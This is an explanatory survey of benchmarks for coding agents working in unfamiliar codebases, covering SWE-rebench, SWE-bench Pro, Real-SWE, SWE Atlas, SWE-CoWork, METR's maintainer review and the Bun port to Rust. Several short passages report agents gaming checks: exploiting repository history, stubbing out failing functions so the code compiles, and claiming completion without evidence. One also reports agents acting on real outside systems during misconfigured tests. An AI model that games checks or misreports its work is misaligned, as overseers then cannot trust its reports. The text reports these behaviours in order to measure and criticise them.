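A company without good documentation may still have a log of the queries its analysts have run. If nearly all the queries about maximum levels in the harbour database include the condition "qf = 0", an agent can infer that the office leaves out estimates as well as calibration readings. Wenz and colleagues give real examples from MIT. Past queries show that the table ACADEMIC_TERMS_ALL includes earlier terms while ACADEMIC_TERMS covers only the current one, and that analysts looking for physical addresses filter out mailing addresses.

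Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026), in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, worked from about 500,000 past queries at Amazon, without schema documentation, and concentrated on 240 frequently used tables. A language model read the queries to find which columns analysts used to join tables, wrote a description of each table and listed the business concepts it covers. The system then built a graph with tables as nodes and joins as links, giving more weight to frequent joins.

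When a question arrives, the system extracts its business concepts too and scores each table by

|E(Q) ∩ E(T)| / |E(Q)|

where E(Q) is the set of concepts in the question and E(T) the set for the table. If a question involves time off, approval and facilities, a table that covers the first two scores 2/3, even if its name is "f_pto_agg". The system also considers similar wording and similar past queries, then follows the links from the best tables to find others that the query may need.

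Two data engineers compared the log-based system's queries with those of a simpler system that used only embeddings to find tables. They preferred the log-based system's query for 70% of the questions and the simpler system's for 10%. But the comparison used only 35 questions, and a language model wrote 25 of them.

In a larger test on 209 questions from BEAVER, 95.7% of the new system's queries ran without errors, compared with 60.8% of the simpler system's. This measures execution validity, which doesn't require a correct answer, so the tidegauge agent's wrong query would have passed. A language model used as a judge rated the new system's query better in 45.5% of cases and the simpler system's better in 34.0%, a much smaller lead. On the 114 questions with one clear answer, it rated the human reference query above the new system's in 64.9% of cases.

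A query that runs can still be far from correct. In one example from BEAVER, the system was asked about instructors on a mailing list called "keeper-zephyr". It mistook the list's name for a department's, ignored the tables on mailing lists, and wrote a query that ran but left several of the requested fields empty.

The BEAVER test also provides little evidence about query logs, because Akgül and colleagues built the graph from the schema files BEAVER supplied, with a language model guessing most of the joins. The test does suggest that working out a database's structure helps an agent write queries that run. Of the two tests, only the small Amazon one used past queries, and it didn't measure execution accuracy.

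*Beyond the Harness* (2026) comes closer to measuring what past queries contribute to correct answers. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 BEAVER questions and scored the results by execution accuracy. Short reference cards summarising past queries did about as well as the queries themselves, and the two together did best, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with 300 questions.

These methods reduce the need for written documentation, but they still depend on people who knew the database well enough to query it. A new database has no query log, and a rarely used table hardly appears in one. A log also contains people's mistakes. If the harbour office's analysts had always forgotten to exclude calibration readings, an agent that learned from their queries would also report 6.55 metres.

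## Changing code in unseen repositories

After an agent finds the right code and understands the libraries and data around it, it still has to make the change. Several benchmarks measure this step almost by itself, because the environment is already built. They differ in what the model hasn't seen. In some, only the issue is newer than the model. Others use less famous repositories, and a few use company code that was never public.

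### Fresh issues in public projects

SWE-rebench, mentioned earlier as a remedy for contamination, needs a steady supply of new issues, so Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole collection process. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They filtered these much as SWE-bench's builders had, but also excluded any that changed more than 15 files, which left about 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's README and build files, wrote up to three installation recipes and revised them if they failed. It produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The system then ran the tests with and without the human repair, and kept a task only if the repair made the failing tests pass and broke no others.

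Badertdinov and colleagues published the resulting 21,336 tasks, from 3,468 repositories, mainly for training agents. The first benchmark set had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. By June 2026, the leaderboard's collection had grown to 860 tasks, all in Python (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to 20 languages, with 32,079 tasks.

Automation provides a continuing supply of tasks, but some of them are faulty. Badertdinov and colleagues used the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified to train a model to predict how reviewers would judge a task. The model agreed with reviewers about whether an issue was clear 79% of the time, but always choosing the more common label would have done just as well, since it applied to about 80% of the issues in that trial. The model agreed with reviewers about whether the tests were fair 67% of the time,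 compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. The team warns that some SWE-rebench tasks may be unsolvable or badly described, which could make scores lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

The team runs every model itself, five times per task, in the same simple harness with the same prompts. It flags a result if the issue is older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, because training data normally ends some months before release. For example, GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, so the team flags its results on all issues from February, although the model probably hadn't trained on them.

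The February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026) covers 57 tasks from 46 repositories. The table gives results in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 64.4 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9 | 73.7 |
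| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.3 | 47.4 |

The leading models perform similarly but differ in consistency. Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks in all five runs, 6 in only some runs, and 17 in none. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 tasks at least once, compared with 40 for Opus 4.6, but only 24 in every run.

Claude Code, running the same Opus 4.6, scored only 58.4%, at more than four times the cost per task. Scale Labs found the opposite with questions about codebases, where models did better in their makers' own harnesses. Claude Code may have scored lower because the SWE-rebench team ran the agents with no person present. Products such as Claude Code sometimes stop to ask a question or wait for approval, and then the run ends without a repair.

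Scores from different months aren't comparable. Between January and February 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 37.9% to 58.5%, although neither model had changed. The tasks were different, and the team had also removed an 80-step limit and begun telling agents the names of functions that some tests call.

Chen and colleagues seem to have used the next batch, a set of 110 issues, for SchrodingerRepo. According to AI-Radar's news report *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the batch covers March into May 2026 because the team has switched from monthly sets to larger ones. TheWinCentral, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium reasoning and 62.7% at the highest setting, presumably on these issues. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in every one of five runs, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4.

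A model may have been trained on a repository even if the issue it is asked to fix is new. Badertdinov and colleagues collected only from projects with permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the code, so model developers have little reason to exclude those projects from their training data. One of the two hardest tasks of November 2025 came from SymPy, a mathematics library that is also one of the 12 projects in the original SWE-bench. The collection leaves out every project that the automatic installer couldn't set up. A score of 65% therefore shows how well an agent handles new work in ordinary public Python projects.

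### Less famous projects

In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Mueller and Vechev (2025) tested whether results on SWE-bench's 12 popular projects hold elsewhere. Their system, SetUpAgent, works out which package versions a project needed at the time of each repair, installs them and runs the tests. They used it to build SWEE-Bench, which extends SWE-bench to hundreds of repositories, and SWA-Bench, which consists of applications rather than the libraries that make up most of SWE-bench.

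Agents' success rates were up to 60% lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench. If this is a relative drop, as the wording suggests, an agent that resolved 30% of SWE-bench tasks could have resolved as few as 12% of the new ones. Most drops were presumably smaller.

Models are less likely to have memorized much about less famous projects, so unfamiliarity may partly explain the lower scores. But Vergopoulos and colleagues also found that the new tasks have less detailed, less well-written issues and need more complex repairs, which would make them harder for anyone. A project with millions of users gets careful bug reports and has people who ask for missing details, while a small application may get one vague sentence. An agent in a company would probably get vague requests too, so the lower scores may be more realistic, whatever their cause.

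### Company code in SWE-bench Pro

Code that was never public makes a much stronger claim to be unseen. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI included some in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories with copyleft licences
- 858 unpublished tasks from 12 other repositories of the same kind, which Scale AI keeps back to check later whether models have been tuned to the public tasks
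- 276 private tasks from 18 startups' codebases

Some of the private codebases came from companies Scale AI had acquired or startups its employees had founded, and it bought others. They are real products, but startup code may be newer and smaller than a bank's or hospital's systems.

Deng and colleagues built each task from two consecutive versions of a codebase. The newer version fixes a bug or adds a feature and comes with tests for it. They left out changes of ten lines or fewer. The average human solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines.

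Engineers built a working environment for each codebase, and people rewrote every task description. The agent receives a problem statement, a list of requirements and, if the tests call new classes or functions by name, those names. One public task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, which looks up missing book details on Amazon and ISBNdb. The agent has to add Google Books as another source. The description specifies which fields to copy and that the program should return nothing if Google Books finds no match or more than one.

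This fixes one of SWE-bench's main faults, since agents no longer fail for choosing a different function name. It also removes some of the work of adapting, because a newcomer to Open Library would normally have to find out from the code or colleagues what should happen when there are two matches. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may be too prescriptive.

They tested models of September 2025 in the SWE-agent harness, with at most 200 turns. The table gives resolve rates in percent.

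| Model | Public tasks (731) | Private tasks (276) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3 | 14.9 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 27 |

In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)*, GPT-5's public score is 23.1%, a negligible difference.

All five models did worse on the private tasks, but some of the gaps could be due to chance. With one attempt per task, a score p on n tasks has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). Opus 4.1's drop is 4.9 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it isn't conclusive. GPT-5's drop of 8.4 points is about three times its standard error. Both calculations treat tasks as independent, but tasks from the same codebase tend to be hard or easy together, so the true standard errors are larger.

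### Unfamiliar code or harder tasks

Scale AI has given two explanations for the gap. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of company codebases. On its leaderboard page, Scale Labs says that private, unseen code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise.

The scores can't show which explanation is right, because the tasks in the two sets aren't matched for difficulty. Results vary greatly even among the public repositories. In some, every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved more than half. With only 11 public codebases and 18 private ones, an unlucky mix of projects could produce a gap of 5 or 8 points. Programming languages may also contribute to the gap, since models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript. If startups use more JavaScript, the private scores would be lower.

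The comparison could also understate the effect of unfamiliarity. If the copyleft licences kept the public repositories out of training data, those repositories were partly unfamiliar too, and using Django instead would have widened the gap.

Giving the same tasks to human engineers who know neither set of codebases would be a better test. If they also solved about a quarter fewer of the private tasks than of the public ones, memory would not be needed to explain the gap. Disguising the public repositories, as in SchrodingerRepo, would show how much familiarity helps agents on those tasks.

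### The rise on the public tasks

The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (OpenAI's figure) within eight months, but part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. On Scale Labs' public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 now scores 41.8% with high reasoning, a limit of 250 turns and no cap on cost. That is 18.5 points more than in the original paper, or about a third of the rise. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 17.6% to 42.7%. The private scores in the table above date from the original conditions, so comparing them with a recent public score would greatly exaggerate the gap between public and private results.

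The leaderboard also shows how much scores depend on who runs the test. In October 2026, its top entries were Muse Spark 1.1 with 61.5% and GPT-5.4 with 59.1%, each with a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. The leaderboard doesn't include most of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, ran its own tests for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a harness that offers only a command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. The harness mattered more for the small GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 38.3% on the command line and 50.7% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic reported. So the developers' figures for these models are roughly right, at least in a favourable harness. The Center also discusses agents that exploit the network or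 the repository's history, which they can do when a harness lets them run any command.

Different teams may not even use the same tasks. *ContextWeaver* (2026) counts 642 tasks in the public release, not 731.

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks, or around 220, are broken. If no correct repair could pass a broken task, the best possible honest score would be about 70%. An agent that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have remembered or guessed what the tests required, or the tests may have accepted repairs that don't fully work. Small differences between top scores therefore mean as little here as on SWE-bench Verified.

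### How the attempts failed

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed SWE-bench Pro attempt and choose one cause of failure from a list. The table shows the percentage of each model's failures attributed to each cause, calculated from the published counts. In the first four rows the agent submitted a change, and in the last three it didn't.

| Cause | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
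|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 35.9 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Syntax error | 24.2 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 30.6 |
| Change in the wrong file | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Other fault in a submitted change | 10.2 | 7.2 | 27.6 | 2.5 |
| Error in using tools | 18.2 | 61.6 | 5.2 | 38.9 |
| Too much text for the context | 7.0 | 1.2 | 35.6 | 7.0 |
| Stuck in a loop | 0.9 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.4 |

The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.1 usually submitted an incorrect change. GPT-5 mostly failed while using the harness's tools, before submitting anything, which helps to explain why it did so much better under other conditions. Sonnet 4 often ran out of context or kept reading files endlessly. It may have been lost in a large codebase, but better handling of long sessions might have fixed the problem.

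Changing the wrong file, the fault one would most expect from an agent unfamiliar with a codebase, caused less than 4% of these four models' failures, but about 8% of GPT-4o's and 10% of those of Qwen3 32B, a small open model. The classification may miss such problems, though. If an agent misunderstood the codebase early on and spent 100 turns building on the mistake, the last 20 turns might show only a syntax error. The counts also include 920 failures for Opus 4.1, although the public set has only 731 tasks, so GPT-5 must have classified some attempts that didn't produce the scores.

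Deng and colleagues classified only failures on public tasks, to avoid leaking the private ones. The table therefore can't show whether agents failed for different reasons in the startups' code.

### Real-SWE: current models on company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) provides more recent evidence on private code. The company licensed codebases that businesses use in production, including an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users, a consumer finance platform that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements, and sales software for large companies. It tested eight models on ten tasks, with eight runs per task, and ran each model in a harness that engineers would normally use with it.

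In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax, and billing reopens on Monday. The businesses on the platform handle tax in three ways. Some set their own rate, some want the rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. The agent has to repair the service so that:

- each business's invoices follow its own method
- customers with an exemption pay no tax, whatever the business's method
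- requests to the tax service contain both addresses, the priced items and the right product category, and go to the test or live version depending on the business's account
- an address that the service rejects leads to a report but doesn't stop the invoice
- the invoice shows the rate, the tax and the total
- the program files the sale with the tax service, under the invoice's number, once the invoice is settled
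- invoices between European parties show both VAT registrations

The tax service is TaxJar, whose API is public, so a model's training may have covered it. But training can't have covered where this company stores a business's tax method, how it records an exemption or which part of the code marks an invoice as settled, and the instructions don't explain any of this. Specific Labs requires only that the agent can reasonably discover whatever the hidden verifier checks, whereas SWE-bench Pro lists the requirements and the function names.

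An agent with an independent 85% chance of getting each of the seven points right would get all of them right only 32% of the time, even though no single point sounds very hard.

The table gives pass@1 on Real-SWE in percent. For the four models that appear in both rankings, it also gives the scores Vals AI measured on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Harness | Real-SWE | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
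| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8 | 95.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8 | 95.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2 | 96.2 |

The four models that solve 93% to 96% of SWE-bench Verified solve 16% to 29% of Real-SWE. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score of the four on Verified and the lowest on Real-SWE. A high score on well-known public projects therefore does not guarantee success with a company's code.

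But the difference of 67 to 80 points doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity, because memory and guesswork raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, as described earlier, and its tasks are much smaller. The Real-SWE tasks often involve several services, with shorter instructions for more work. An agent might fail many of them even in a codebase it knew well. The results do show that the best agents of September 2026 fail in most attempts when the code is private, the task is large and the instructions leave out the details.

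### How much ten tasks can show

Each model's score on Real-SWE comes from 80 runs on only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13. The scores might have been quite different if Specific Labs had chosen ten other tasks.

Suppose there are n tasks with r runs each. Let s be the standard deviation of the true success rates between tasks, and v the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error of the score is then

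SE = √(s²/n + v/(n·r))

An agent that nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others has a large s. If s is 0.35, for illustration, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of 0.35/√10, or about 11 percentage points. For an average success rate m, v equals m(1 − m) − s², which is about 0.115 at Fable 5.1's 38.8%. The full standard error is then 11.7 points, and a range of two standard errors either way would run from about 15% to 62%.

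More runs per task would hardly reduce the standard error. It would still be 11.4 points with 16 runs per task, but would fall to 8.3 with 20 tasks and 8 runs each.

The comparison between two models is somewhat more reliable than either score, because both attempt the same tasks and a hard task lowers both scores. If the difference between two models' success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average difference is about 8 points. In that case, Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance, while its 22.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol probably wouldn't be.

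The same problem affects larger benchmarks. On the February leaderboard of SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 has a published standard error of 0.7 points, which covers only the variation between runs of the same 57 tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the tasks every time and 17 never, so its success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.45 between tasks. Dividing by √57 gives a standard error of roughly 6 points, more than the gap between first and seventh place in the table above, although here too the models attempted the same tasks.

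None of this accounts for how the tasks were chosen. Specific Labs has a commercial interest in Real-SWE, and a benchmark that the leading models mostly fail attracts more attention than one they pass. Scale AI, which produced the other set of private tasks discussed here, also sells data and evaluations to AI developers. That doesn't make their results wrong, but outsiders can't inspect the private tasks, so results from researchers with no commercial interest would be more convincing.

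A company can test how well an agent would do in its own code by building tasks from the code's history, using pairs of consecutive versions as Deng and colleagues did. With a standard deviation of 0.35 between tasks, it would need about 50 tasks to get the standard error down to 5 percentage points, and each task would need tests that accept any correct solution.

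## Checking whether the work is finished

After changing the code, an agent has to decide whether to stop. A benchmark checks the result afterwards with hidden tests, but in an unfamiliar project the agent has to work out what would count as success, then find or write a check for it. Agents often get this wrong. In DeployBench, for instance, most agents that stopped early and failed had reported a working setup.

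Suppose the harbour office asks an agent to make tidegauge send a warning when the water at North Pier rises above 4 metres. The agent adds a function, then writes a test that supplies a reading of 4.5 metres and expects a warning. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has finished. The work could still be wrong in any of these ways:

- The check is too weak. A function that sent a warning for every reading, however low, would pass the same test.
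- The agent never discovered a requirement. The office doesn't want a flood warning for the calibration readings of 6.55 metres, but the request didn't mention this.
- The change breaks a convention. Tidegauge keeps all its limits in a settings file, but the agent wrote the 4 metres into the code. Every test passes, and the project's maintainers would still send the change back.

The agent can fix the weak test itself by adding a reading of 3.5 metres and expecting no warning. But more tests won't reveal the calibration problem, because the agent writes them from its own understanding of the task. To find that problem, it has to look at the data or ask someone. It can learn about the settings file only from the surrounding code, a contributor guide or a reviewer.

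Running a check can also do harm. If the agent tests the warning with the office's real address list, everyone on it gets a false alarm. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents in misconfigured tests had acted on real outside systems.

### Writing tests that can fail

The Test Writing part of SWE Atlas measures whether agents can write the tests they need. Scale Labs had engineers write 90 tasks based on 11 open-source repositories that were missing tests for some important workflow. The agent gets a description of the behaviour to test and must find the relevant code, choose the cases, write the tests and list them in a file. The result must pass three checks.

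1. A language model confirms that the list matches the tests the agent added.
2. Every listed test must pass on the working code. Scale Labs then removes the code under test, usually by putting in a stub that does nothing, and now every listed test must fail. This is a simple form of mutation testing, in which someone breaks a program on purpose to see whether its tests notice.
3. A language model compares the tests with an expert's checklist. They must cover every case that the expert considered essential.

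The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | In its maker's harness | In mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| GLM 5 | – | 28.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 18.6 |

With 90 tasks, the order of the top few models is uncertain. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

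One task involved a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages it had already processed, where it should do nothing. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls, and left both messages in the mailbox. For the mutation test, Scale Labs replaced the function's whole body with an instruction to return 0. GPT-5.4's test passed on this broken code because a function that never does anything also meets all three conditions. The reference solution instead tested cases where the function has a visible effect, such as a rule that deletes messages and reduces the mailbox from three messages to one.

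Among the failures, Scale Labs repeatedly found agents that wrote many tests with weak assertions. They tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Sometimes they tested the wrong scenario because they had misunderstood the codebase. Writing more tests didn't help, and the better models wrote fewer.

The mutation test is a fairly weak check. The tidegauge test would pass it because removing the warning function makes the tidegauge test fail. Real bugs tend to be smaller, such as a comparison with the wrong limit. The expert's checklist is meant to catch what the mutation test misses, and models met its essential items 10 to 15 points less often than they passed the mutation test.

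These tasks are easier than checking one's own work in that the code already functions, so the agent can run it to see what a correct result looks like. An agent that has just written new code has no correct version to consult, and a test built from the new code's output would treat any mistakes as correct. The tasks are also harder in that the agent must cover every case on an expert's list, which it doesn't have to do to catch its own bug. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents check their work properly, but it shows that they can't be relied on to write thorough tests unsupervised.

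Checking whether the work is finished remains difficult even when an agent has a few ready-made examples to test against. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents in 25 tasks. Each coding agent could try its work on a few sample cases, and the researchers then graded the work on cases it hadn't seen. Recurring failures included work that fitted only the samples, code that looked complete but didn't form a working program, and claims of completion without evidence.

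### Requirements scattered among colleagues

In most benchmarks, the task description contains everything the agent must do. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) instead gives the agent only a short handoff note and places it in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom has particular responsibilities and knows only some of the facts. The agent must find out what is wanted, resolve contradictions in the evidence and make the change, which hidden tests then evaluate. The benchmark has 101 assignments from 101 real repositories in 11 programming languages.

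In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the note averages a little over 200 words and that the important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent can also consult a project board, several versions of documents, chat histories and old proposals for code changes. At the end, it writes its own handover note.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 11 models. Each passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests, but Astra completed only 8 of the 101 assignments and Opus 5.5 completed 7. The other nine models each completed at most 1%, according to *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026) on the Russian site Linux.org.ru.

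A large gap between partial and complete success isn't unusual. In a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, agents averaged 78.1% on payment integrations, while 29.4% of runs passed every required check (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). Any task with many parts produces some gap like this, as the billing example from Real-SWE showed.

SWE-CoWork tested how much the missing information mattered by giving Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Each model's pass rate on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments it completed stayed the same.

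Undiscovered requirements clearly caused some of Astra's failures, since its 16-point gain equals over two-fifths of the tests it had been failing. The report on Linux.org.ru therefore goes too far in concluding that agents understand the tasks and just can't do them. But even with no requirements missing, other faults spoiled nearly every assignment. The result for complete assignments is also imprecise, because with only eight successes in 101, a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

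Xuan also reports where individual requirements got lost. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a requirement to the colleague responsible, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because colleagues sometimes put off answering. According to the Linux.org.ru report, agents never asked again in about a third of these cases. Even after obtaining a requirement, agents sometimes implemented only part of it, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests.

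Some of this looks more like poor record-keeping than poor programming. An agent could keep a list of open questions, then go through it and test each requirement separately before declaring the work finished. How much that would help is unknown. Simulated colleagues may also differ from real ones, who might point out a misunderstanding or never reply.

Written history can be just as hard to use. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested agents on taking over ongoing projects, where the project's history contains part of what a new request requires. GPT-6 Astra in Codex delivered everything required on four of 37 requests (10.8%), and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did so on two (5.4%). Across six combinations of model and harness, the average success rate was 5.0% with the full history (11 of 222) and 2.7% when the researchers had filtered the history for relevance (6 of 222). With so few successes, the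 filtering may have made no difference.

### Changes that pass the tests and still face rejection

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured what tests miss by having project maintainers review agents' work. Merging a PR, or pull request, into main means adding a proposed change to the official version of the code. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, judged 296 agent-written changes for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

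The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did so for one of 27 issues.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their projects' past decisions. To allow for this, METR had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR then divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

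Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with a gap of 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR also estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. These time estimates are less reliable because the benchmark's tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths.

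Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem in the issue, and some solved it but broke other code. In both cases the benchmark's tests were too weak to catch the failure, whereas the tests described earlier rejected good repairs. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did markedly worse than the Claude models on this last point.

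Minor objections did not explain most of the rejections. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, yet the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error implies. With only 47 human changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anything from 42% to 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have made the agents look worse. Those changes had already been through review, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. But METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review,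 and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

All five models are now out of date. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best of their time. So the study doesn't establish how large the gap is for current agents.

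The problem could be larger in unfamiliar projects, since the models had probably trained on the code of all three projects. If agents broke conventions there, they would presumably break more in a company's code that they had never seen, unless they looked for examples.

The Refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas give newer evidence that working code can still fall short of what a task requires. Every model Scale Labs tested in mini-SWE-agent passed the tests on 60% to 80% of these tasks, but success rates were only 10% to 39% when an expert's checklist also counted. Agents often added the new structure and left the old one in place. For example, Sonnet 4.6 had to combine two methods of the load-testing tool k6 into one and remove the parts this made obsolete. It wrote the new method but kept the old ones. A hidden test failed because of a different fault in the same change, but no test would have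 caught the leftover code.

*sudo L7* (2026) judges agents as a company might judge a senior engineer. More than half of its pass criteria concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can fail for not pointing out a risk or for claiming too much in its report. The strongest agents passed only about half of their attempts.

An unnoticed fault matters more when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) took chains of twenty requests from the histories of real repositories and had agents work through them in order. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, and completed fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Verified agent code was almost as good a foundation for later work as human code. The trouble came from mistakes that the agents hadn't noticed,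 and asking agents to review the work did little good because they could hardly tell correct changes from incorrect ones.

### The Bun port

If weak checking is what holds agents back, they should do much better where good checks already exist. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, can often detect. In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate the whole program into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

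Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this is an employee's account of his own company's model, but its main claim is easy to check. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

The port relied heavily on Bun's tests. They are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million separate checks. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents began with about 16,000 compiler errors, then got simple commands running and turned to the tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged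 the port once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows and he had confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before having the agents work on all 1,448.

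For most of the 11 days he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents working in the same folder were undoing each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. When he told them to get all the parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, so the code compiled but those functions no longer did anything. This is the same problem of a weak check as in the tidegauge example, on a large scale, and it took a person to notice it. The tests would presumably have exposed many of the stubs later, but after much wasted work.

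Two more agents reviewed every change and were told only to look for faults. Sumner considers this review important, while *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found agents to be poor reviewers. Both may be right, because Bun's reviewers could compare each Rust file with the Zig original, which is much easier than judging new code against a vague request. But the reviewers may have contributed less than Sumner thinks, and the tests may have caught most of the mistakes.

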